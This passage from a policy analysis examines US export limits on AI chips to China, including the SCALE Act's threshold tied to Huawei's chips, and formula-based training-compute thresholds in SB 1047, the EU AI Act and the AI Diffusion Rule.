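The formula does not account for China's own chipmaking ability. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, raised this objection in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025. It opposed tying the limit to "America's chipmaking capabilities", giving as examples the "fourth best chip" and a chip with half the performance of the best. The committee preferred a limit slightly above what China can make for itself.

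Suppose that the limit and the best Chinese chip both start at a score of 5,000, and that American chips triple in speed with each generation while Chinese ones improve by half. After two generations the limit is 45,000 and the best Chinese chip scores 11,250. The fastest American chip that Chinese developers can buy, which at first only matched the best Chinese chip, is now four times as fast. If Chinese chips improved faster than American ones, the limit would eventually fall below the best Chinese chip, and the United States would be forbidding the sale of some chips no faster than China's own.

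Mast objected to the sales more generally, telling a January 2026 hearing that free sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let the Chinese Communist Party "overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Lawmakers and expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to displace the United States as the leader in AI, but warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military programmes.

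A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14,300 B200s or 32,500 H200s, whose peak speed equals the H100's. The H200s draw about 9 megawatts more in total. Using them makes the run more expensive, but it would hardly stop a company the size of Alibaba.

For this reason the 50% cap may protect the American lead better than the lag does. Suppose each of three chip generations is three times as fast as the last, and American customers buy the same number of chips from each and keep them all running. If the first generation provides one unit of computing, the American total is 1 + 3 + 9, or 13 units. With a one-generation lag and no cap, China could buy as many chips from the first two generations as it could afford. The cap would limit it to half of 1 + 3, or 2 units, about 15% of the American total. With the cap and a two-generation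 lag, it would get at most half a unit, about 4%.

### Market share and dependence

Supporters of sales reply that China's progress depends partly on what America sells. Chipmakers pay for their next design out of sales of the current one, so each large order that goes to Nvidia leaves Huawei with less to invest. Software adds to the effect, because developers need time and skilled engineers to move programs written and tuned for Nvidia's chips to another maker's, and switching becomes more expensive the more programs they build for Nvidia. With American sales, the Chinese chip in the hypothetical example might improve by less than half each generation.

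This would leave China with better computers but a weaker chip industry, which is a good trade for the United States only if China stays dependent on American chips. Washington could later threaten to cut off supplies, but China would keep the chips it had already bought and the models it had already trained. The argument also assumes that Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. In a shortage they may buy every chip they can get from either country, in which case Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

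Beijing also has to allow the purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark "insulting" and told technology companies to halt H20 orders. The H200 has been a larger test of whether Beijing will allow such purchases.

### Approvals, deliveries and the stockpile in Hong Kong

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they could carry out 27 of the 90-day training runs at once. The approvals cover both Nvidia and AMD chips and date from December 2025 to May 2026. The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals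 for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not establish that anyone received them.

The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The January rule excludes military users as the export regulations define them but does not mention the Pentagon's list, so being on that list did not by itself disqualify a buyer. Case-by-case review also depends on the people who conduct it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

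Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers, and deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). China cleared the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Placing them in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China.

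By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At 40% utilisation, a company with 10,000 H200s would need roughly 290 days for the 10^26 run.

Nvidia reported a firmer figure of $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, gave the figure on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia did not book most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter, or the anonymous sources overstated its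 size.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, but she did not explain why. Political opinion had also turned against sales. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid questions about chip smuggling, but was back in the job when the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 3 December. There, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

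Chinese companies still wanted American chips. At the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card. This demand supports Lutnick's view that Chinese developers rely on American technology. But Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. Under that policy, China imports American chips for the work its own chips do worst and reserves much of the remaining demand for Huawei and other domestic makers. Beijing therefore decides how far Chinese companies come to depend on the chips that the American limit allows them to buy.

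## The case for a limit tied to what China can make

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposes tying the export limit to Chinese chips instead of American ones. American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the ones it already makes in quantity. The idea resembles the foreign-availability test that American officials applied to computer exports in the 1990s, which depended on whether the buyer could get a comparable product elsewhere.

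### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar began making this case in July 2025, after the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20. In speeches covered by Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, he accepted that such sales spread American technology and help pay for the next generation of chips. But he objected that the H20 far exceeded anything China could have made without American help. In his letter to Lutnick of 25 August, he proposed a policy based on that objection, which the letter called a "rolling technical threshold".

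In that letter, the House Select Committee on China proposed selling China only chips that were at most "a marginal improvement" on the best it could make at commercial scale. BIS would compare chips on TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess, with at least medium confidence, which chips China could make and how many, and BIS would set the limit accordingly. Chinese customers who rented chips from American cloud companies would face the same limit.

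Moolenaar objected that a limit based on American chips ignores what China can make. He also argued that Nvidia benefits at the expense of other American companies, because chips "even moderately better" than China's own would help Chinese companies compete with cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft and with AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A chip no better than Huawei's can still add a great deal to China's computing power if Huawei cannot make enough chips. Moolenaar called this danger "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and paired the limit on each chip with a cap on China's total. Chinese-made and imported chips together were to provide no more than 10% of the computing power in the United States. The cap was therefore tied to American capability, which he had rejected as the measure for a single chip.

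### The SCALE Act, step by step

Moolenaar put the proposal into a bill in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It applies to "entities of concern", which include companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and any company more than 10% owned by people or firms from those countries. The procedure would run as follows:

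1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of these countries' AI hardware. The measures must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. The bill drops performance density from the required list.
2. Within another 90 days, they report to Congress on the quantity and quality of the hardware each country makes, imports and uses remotely.
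3. Within a year of enactment, and at least once a year after that, the Secretary sets an upper limit. It may not exceed 110% of the performance of the most capable Chinese chip in sustained mass production. To count, a chip's output must be large enough to meet at least 25% of yearly demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern.
4. BIS refuses applications for anything above the limit. If no Chinese chip passes the 25% test, it refuses every application for AI hardware.
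5. The Secretary may not set a lower limit than the year before without telling Congress in writing that a specific national security threat requires it.
6. For chips below the limit, BIS presumes refusal if a sale would take the adversaries' total hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States.

The 110% figure is a maximum. The Secretary could set a lower limit in the first year, and the bill does not oblige BIS to approve sales under the limit. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), existing controls, such as those on blacklisted companies, would still apply. Applicants would also have to certify facts much like those in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

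The bill would let companies sell chips up to 1.1 times (110%) as powerful as China's. MeriTalk, a trade publication, misreported this as "up to 110% more powerful", which would be 2.1 times as powerful.

The bill has made little visible progress. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as in committee. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The SCALE Act was not among the six bills that David Feith, a former official on President Trump's National Security Council, singled out for Scott's committee in June.

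### Two American chips against Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits processing a user's prompt, the first stage of answering it. The 950DT has faster memory for training models and generating the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts both at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H100.

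The older Ascend 910C has a higher TPP, about 12,500, because Huawei built it from larger pieces of silicon. Its memory bandwidth is 3,200 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 but a bandwidth of 4,000, while the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The next table compares the two Nvidia chips with limits based on each Ascend chip.

| Chip that sets the limit | TPP limit (110%) | Bandwidth limit (110%), GB/s | H20 | H200 |
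|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,800 | 1,760 | Passes on TPP, fails on bandwidth | Fails on both |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4,400 | Passes on both | Fails on both |
| Ascend 910C | 13,750 | 3,520 | Passes on TPP, fails on bandwidth | Fails on both |

The H200 exceeds the limit on either measure, whichever chip sets it. (On MeriTalk's reading, the TPP limit based on the 950 would be 16,800, and the H200 would pass.) The H20 is a harder case because the bill refers to "the most capable" Chinese chip without specifying how to rank a chip with more processing power against one with faster memory.

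It also gives no method for combining the results. If a chip must pass on every measure, the H20 fails because its memory is much faster than the 950PR's. If passing on one is enough, the H20 qualifies, but so does Nvidia's far more powerful B200, because its links to other chips are slightly slower than the Ascend 950's. A combined score would avoid both extremes, but the choice of formula could decide the outcome. The H20 has 0.30 times the TPP of the 950PR and 2.5 times the bandwidth. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.40, well above the limit of 1.10, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.86, well below it.

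The most natural reading is that a chip must pass on every measure, since a limit that chips could exceed on one measure would be weak. This reading gives a lot of weight to whatever China does worst. Huawei used slow memory in the 950PR because fast memory was scarce, and that choice would then determine which American chips could go to China.

Two other provisions would probably affect H20 exports more than the chip's speed would. The bill defines AI hardware by BIS's existing control entries, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below them, so the limit would not apply to the chip unless the Secretary added it by regulation. If it were added, the bill's version of the 50% cap would leave Nvidia an allowance close to zero, because Nvidia made the H20 for China.

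The American product that fits best is the RTX Pro 6000, which Nvidia already sells in the United States. By Epoch AI's figures, it matches the 950PR almost exactly in processing power and memory bandwidth.

The limit could rise quickly. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 9,600 gigabytes per second. If the chip also doubles the 950's processing power, as Huawei intends, and sells in enough volume, the limits would be about 17,600 for TPP and 10,560 gigabytes per second for bandwidth. The H200 would then be within both limits. The B200 would be within the bandwidth limit but have about twice the permitted TPP.

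### Can anyone measure China's output?

The 25% test requires an estimate of how many chips China makes, and existing estimates differ widely. Moolenaar's letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. The gap depends partly on what counts as made in China, because many of Huawei's chips that year contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. The SCALE Act counts only chips designed by an entity of concern and "physically fabricated" in China. That excludes a processor made in Taiwan, but the bill does not mention memory. A Chinese-made processor with smuggled Korean memory might therefore help raise the limit, even though China could not have made the whole product.

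Epoch AI estimates that 2026 output of Ascend chips will be 1.5 million, including about 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The bill applies the 25% test to each "individual item", so the 950PR would pass only if total demand were no more than 3 million chips, and the 950DT only if it were no more than about 1.3 million.

Demand is probably higher than that. Exporters asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million American AI chips. Adding Huawei's output brings the total to 4.9 million, and the 950PR makes up 15% of that. The applications may overlap or cover more than one year, but if real demand for American chips were half as large, the 950PR's share would still be only 23%. Its share would be smaller if officials measured demand in computing power, since an H200 provides about as much as two Ascend 950s. If officials counted chips but treated the 950PR and 950DT as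 one item, the pair would make up 22% of the total, or 33% if demand for American chips were half as large.

On these numbers, the SCALE Act would most likely begin as a ban. In a 2025 letter quoted by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all". A ban would fit his view that China is far behind, but it fits poorly with the bill's stated policy of "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers with American products.

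An administration could probably change the result by choosing a different estimate of demand, which depends on price and on whether the Secretary counts what Chinese companies would buy freely or only what Beijing lets them buy. That estimate determines whether the 110% threshold applies at all, and nobody outside the government could fully check it. This weakens Moolenaar's argument that the threshold is an objective standard that spares companies from guessing what officials will do next, although the 110% figure itself is objective enough.

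Beijing could also influence the result. The Chinese government has rationed the capacity of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, to give Huawei's orders priority, according to a December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). It could also have SMIC concentrate on one Ascend model, which would bring that model closer to 25% without increasing China's total output. Spreading the same capacity over several models would keep each one further from 25%.

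Faking production figures would be a cheaper way to raise the limit, but American intelligence agencies would look for evidence of real deliveries. Beijing also doesn't need to manipulate the limit to keep American chips out, because it can block imports, as it did with most H200s in 2026. Chinese leaders would have the strongest incentive to distort the figures if they wanted better American chips than the rule allows.

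### When demand outgrows a qualifying chip

A Chinese chip can stop setting the limit even as its output rises. Suppose Huawei makes 750,000 units of a chip in a year when Chinese demand is 2.5 million. The chip meets 30% of demand and sets the limit. The next year Huawei makes a million, but demand doubles to 5 million, so the chip's share falls to 20% and it no longer qualifies. If no other Chinese chip qualifies, BIS must refuse every application, even though the American chips have not changed and China's industry has grown.

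The bar on lowering the limit doesn't clearly prevent this, because the text supports two readings. On one, the limit stays where it was on paper while BIS refuses everything beneath it. A chipmaker would argue for the other, that a complete ban amounts to a limit of zero, which the Secretary cannot impose without identifying a specific threat.

The conflict is more direct if a weaker chip still qualifies. Suppose the 950DT sets the bandwidth limit at 4,400 and then drops below 25%, leaving only the 950PR. The 110% rule would require a limit of no more than 1,760, while the bar on reductions would require at least 4,400. The bar's phrase "in no case" suggests that the higher limit would stand. Growth in Chinese demand is hardly a "specific and identified" threat, so the Secretary might have no lawful ground for lowering the limit.

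Supporters can argue that a shortage in China is a sensible time to tighten the limit, because that is when extra American chips would help its developers most. But the bar on reductions is meant to give companies stability, and a chipmaker that had planned its production around the limit could lose the whole market because its customers wanted more chips. Averaging demand over three years, or letting a chip keep its place until its share fell below 15%, would make such reversals less common.

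### The cap on total computing power

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would also have capped most countries' computing power, at a fixed total of 790 million TPP over three years (roughly 50,000 H100s), unless they or their data centers qualified for exceptions. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May. Moolenaar's cap, by contrast, is a percentage, so it would grow with American data centers.

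The bill's 5% is half the figure in his letter, and China has probably passed it already. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million. The United States would need the equivalent of 40 million H100s for that to be 5% of the American total. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's entire worldwide output in 2026 at 23 million. American data centers also use other companies' chips and chips from earlier years, but China has added more as well, and the bill counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS would therefore begin with a presumption against nearly every sale, even if a Huawei chip passed the 25% test.

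Enforcing the cap would require better data than anyone has. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. If the American total were 30 million, the 5% allowance would be 1.5 million, only slightly more than the width of that range. The bill also applies the cap separately to each measure. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth than on processing power, so its production would use up the bandwidth allowance sooner.

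Because Chinese-made chips count towards the total, each one Huawei installs leaves less room for American sales. As China became more self-sufficient, American companies would have to withdraw from a market where the bill is meant to keep them dominant. This makes sense if the aim is to limit China's AI capabilities, but it works against the other aim of keeping China dependent on American chips.

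### The committee veto

Starting two years after the first assessment, the Secretary could change the measures on 90 days' notice. No change or removal would take effect if either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee objected in writing.

This clause would almost certainly fail in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule the Attorney General's decision not to deport an immigrant. The Court held that Congress can alter legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A single committee's objection is even further from that procedure.

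The rest of the bill could probably survive without the clause, since the yearly limit does not depend on it, but the Secretary would have more freedom than the drafters intended. A Secretary who wanted to permit chips like the H20 could remove memory bandwidth from the list, and the committees could delay the decision only for the 90-day notice period. They would still have political influence, because agencies rarely ignore the committees that oversee them. Congress could lawfully keep the notice period and drop the veto, as the Mast amendment does for certain licences.

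### Would the sales slow Huawei down?

Moolenaar expects sales of chips just above China's own level to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When he published his letter, a technology industry group praised the idea and security advocates renewed their calls for strict bans, according to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await ‘diffusion rule’ successor* (2025). One critic doubted that the United States could create a lasting dependency "that China desperately wants to avoid". AEI's *US-China* (2026) makes the same objection in its subtitle, "You Can’t Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab".

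Some critics on the other side think that restricting chips drives China to replace them. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, argued a few months before Moolenaar's letter that broad chip controls were hastening China's rise (ITIF, 2025). It preferred to restrict the machines that make advanced chips, because China would find those harder to replace. In his testimony, Feith responded to this type of argument by saying that China had built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. He expected looser controls to "subsidize" China's chip industry. His examples show that Beijing does not need export controls as a motive, but they don't show how much faster or slower it would move with American chips on sale.

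American chip sales would slow Huawei only if they took orders away from it, and at present they probably wouldn't. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output is limited mainly by a shortage of fast memory rather than a lack of customers.

The better argument for allowing sales is that they could slow Huawei's progress on software. Nvidia's tools are more mature than Huawei's, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips despite help from Huawei's engineers. According to Epoch AI, export controls could help Huawei catch up by pushing more work onto its chips, where developers find faults that Huawei then fixes. American sales would reduce that work, so Huawei would have fewer chances to find and fix faults. But they would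 also give China more than the 110% figure implies, because a chip that is 10% faster on paper and has better software can be considerably faster in use.

American chip sales would start to take orders from Huawei once it could meet most of China's demand. The 25% test permits sales well before that point, when Chinese companies could still be short of up to three-quarters of the chips they want. A higher figure, perhaps 60% or 70%, would do more to crowd out Huawei, because American chips would arrive when they could displace Chinese ones. But it would also delay legal sales by several more years, and in that time Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself, apart from smuggled and rented chips.

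## The case for training thresholds that move by formula

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call an indexed threshold for training runs a dynamic value, as opposed to a fixed value that regulators update. A dynamic value changes without anyone having to notice that it is outdated and win agreement on a new one. But legislators have to decide in advance what it should follow, and somebody has to measure that.

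A dynamic threshold could follow the price of computing, the pace of hardware improvement or the size of the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override any such formula, because it cannot reflect new evidence about which models are dangerous.

### A threshold in dollars

A cost formula holds constant the amount a developer has to spend before the law applies:

threshold in FLOP = dollar sum × FLOP per dollar

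The argument for setting a threshold in dollars is that it keeps the regulatory burden off universities and start-ups. A training run's compute is roughly proportional to its cost, so a high threshold spares them. Unlike a fixed number of FLOP, a dollar threshold continues to spare them as computing gets cheaper.

California's legislature passed a version of this formula in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the threshold was in effect either 10^26 FLOP or the amount that $100 million would buy, whichever was larger. It would stay at 10^26 FLOP until $100 million bought more than that,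 and then rise as computing prices fell.

The timing depends on chip rental prices. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run takes about 70 million hours of H100 time or 31 million hours of B200 time. The cost test would therefore start to matter when an H100 rented for less than about $1.42 an hour, or a B200 for less than $3.24. The next table shows how much training $100 million buys on B200s under different assumptions. The prices are illustrative, and those for owned chips assume $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, network and building, plus 40 cents an hour for electricity and upkeep.

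| How the developer values the computing | Cost of one B200 for an hour | Resulting threshold, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | $3.00 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Cheaper cloud rental | $2.00 | 1.62 × 10^26 |
| Cloud rental, after seven years of 3% inflation have raised the sum to $123 million | $3.00 | 1.33 × 10^26 |
| Owned chip, written off over four years | $1.83 | 1.77 × 10^26 |
| Owned chip, written off over two years | $3.25 | 1.00 × 10^26 |

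If developers could use their own costs, an accounting decision about how long a chip lasts would move the threshold by 77%. SB 1047 avoided this by applying cloud prices to everyone, including developers that own their chips. But cloud companies charge different rates for a single chip rented by the hour and for thousands of chips reserved for a year, and the bill did not say which rates to average. It left the estimate to the developer, who only had to make it "reasonably". A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 46 million hours of B200 time. At $2.00 an hour it costs $93 million and falls outside the law, while at $2.50 it costs $116 million and is covered. The developer would choose which price to use, though the state's lawyers could later dispute that choice.

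The dollar sum itself was easier to administer. From 2026 it would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. That rounding was far more precise than the other half of the test, which could easily be wrong by $20 million.

SB 1047 also paired an operations threshold with a cost threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The implied price per operation is a third of that implied by 10^26 operations and $100 million, so the cost test for fine-tuning would have begun to matter much later.

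From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar minimum, according to Inside Global Tech. That would have made the law hard to tighten. Suppose better training methods made a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as dangerous as a 10^26 model had been, and the agency lowered the threshold to match. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, the smaller run would cost about $10 million, and the cost test would still exempt it. A dollar minimum protects small developers even if their models become dangerous. SB 53, which California enacted a year after the veto, uses a revenue test instead of a cost test. Revenue is much easier to audit than the market value of a training run.

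### A schedule based on hardware progress

A legislature could avoid measuring prices by writing an expected rate of improvement into the law:

threshold after t years = starting value × 2^(t / doubling time)

The doubling time is the number of years hardware takes to become twice as good, for instance in computing per dollar. Anyone could calculate the limit for any future date, so a developer planning a training run two years ahead would know which limit would apply. The next table starts at 10^26 FLOP and compares two doubling times.

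| Years after the start | Doubling every two years | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 7 | 1.13 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

After seven years, one threshold is more than twice the other. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows every year, and the formula can't correct it because it uses no new information after the law passes. If chip progress stalled, the threshold would keep rising until a legislature or agency stopped it.

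A threshold that rose exactly in line with chip efficiency would still not keep up with AI training, because companies also buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the most weight to a projection in which the number of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, chip efficiency by 1.65 and the share of that capacity in use for AI by 1.5. Together these make the computing used for AI grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. A threshold that rose by a factor of 1.65 a year would therefore fall behind total AI computing by a factor of about two every year. The number of models above it would keep growing, though more slowly than under a fixed threshold.

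Another objection is one of principle, and it applies to cost formulas as well. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing does not make a model trained with a given number of operations any safer, so regulators who raise the threshold to reduce the cost of compliance and oversight accept more risk in return. That trade may be sensible when many developers are newly covered and their models have proved harmless, but a price index or a doubling time does not measure harm.

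### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier formula follows the biggest models directly:

threshold = chosen fraction × FLOP of the largest known training run

Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far, and Kumar and Manning describe how a regulator could apply it. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would identify the largest model, and for the next three months the duties would apply to any newly trained model that reached the threshold. If the record were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for that quarter would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Fixing the threshold for a quarter gives developers some certainty, although a large training run can easily last longer than that.

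To compare this approach with fixed thresholds, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each would catch. They projected the total computing available for AI, assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. Their published counts for fixed thresholds are running totals, while those for the frontier formula include only the models released each year, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. The next table converts the fixed-threshold counts to yearly figures by subtracting each year's median total from the next year's.

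| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |
| Four-year total | 142 | 81 | 60 |

Over the four years, the frontier formula covers about three-quarters as many models as a fixed threshold of 10^26. Its main advantage is that it keeps the regulator's yearly workload level. An office staffed to assess 15 new models in 2025 would still be about the right size in 2028, while under the fixed threshold its workload would have grown almost fivefold.

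The count stays level because the compute spent on smaller models tends to grow along with the largest run. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run uses 30% of all training compute, the models in that band together use three times as much as the largest run. If they average a quarter of its size, there are 12 of them. When every run becomes ten times bigger, the proportions don't change and there are still 12 models in the band, but more models exceed a fixed threshold.

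This result depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run used only 10% of training compute, the same calculation would give 36 models. The actual share has ranged from 46% in 2020 to about 10% in 2024. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest has not been especially steady either. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and the median estimate for 2024 is 31. Kumar and Manning took OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2024, though it was smaller than Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023, at 5 × 10^25. When the largest model stops growing, other developers catch up and the formula covers more of their models. The forecast for 2028 has a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models, and a regulator would need many more staff for 35 than for 7.

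The formula also means that one company's training run can greatly change everyone else's duties. Suppose the record is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer then trains a model with ten times as much. The threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, so a new model slightly smaller than the old record-holder would escape regulation, even though it is as capable as a similar model that the law covered a month earlier. Kumar and Manning accept that this matters if a model's danger depends on its absolute compute rather than its distance from the frontier.

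A further problem is that outsiders can only estimate the record. If their estimates range from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27, a one-tenth rule gives thresholds from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26. A regulator would need confidential reports from the leading developers and would have to publish a threshold based on them. Anyone could then multiply the threshold by ten to find the record, although rounding would help to conceal it.

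A law could instead cover a set number of models, such as the five largest. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals were training at the same time. One company could also fill all five places. Ranking developers by their largest model would prevent that, but developers still could not know in advance whether they would be covered.

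The EU AI Act has a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it also defines systemic risk relative to the frontier. A model can be classified as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, because the law would have included a date if it referred to a particular time. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, because leaving it unchanged extends the law well beyond the models its definition describes.

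### Moving limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule, is the closest the United States has come to putting such formulas into effect. Besides capping chip exports, the rule required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private rather than letting anyone download them.

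The licence requirement started at 10^26 operations, but a note to the rule allowed the limit to rise:

limit = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open model

"Match" meant reaching the same capability on a combination of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. This applies the logic of foreign availability to software, and it gives the moving limit a justification that a price index lacks, because controlling a closed model achieves very little once a stronger open one is available worldwide.

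The limit could go up but not down. The note said that, to provide certainty, the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, so developers could export closed models below that figure without a licence. If better published methods later cut the requirement to 1.5 × 10^26, the limit would stay at 3 × 10^26. If someone released an open model that took 8 × 10^26 operations to match, the limit would rise to 8 × 10^26. At the time, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the formula had no immediate effect.

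A second limit moved with the first. Developers could fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without a licence if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher. With that figure at 3 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

Officials applying the formula would have had to estimate the compute for a training run that nobody had carried out. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the Department of Energy could publish technical opinions on the figure, and an exporter could ask BIS to classify a particular model. Even with an accurate estimate, the formula could have exempted a closed model more capable than any open one, which would have defeated the exemption's purpose. BIS wrote that closed developers' private methods let them get more capability from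 the same amount of computing. A company with such methods could therefore train a model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations, surpass the best open model and still fall below a limit of 3 × 10^26. BIS could have avoided this by comparing the closed model's benchmark results with the open model's, but developers would then have had to finish training before they knew whether they needed a licence.

For chips, the rule let data-center companies that passed a security review build up computing power in most countries outside a group of close allies, up to a limit for each company in each country. The limit rose every quarter until 2027. The next table converts the limit into H100s and into the largest training run those chips could complete in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

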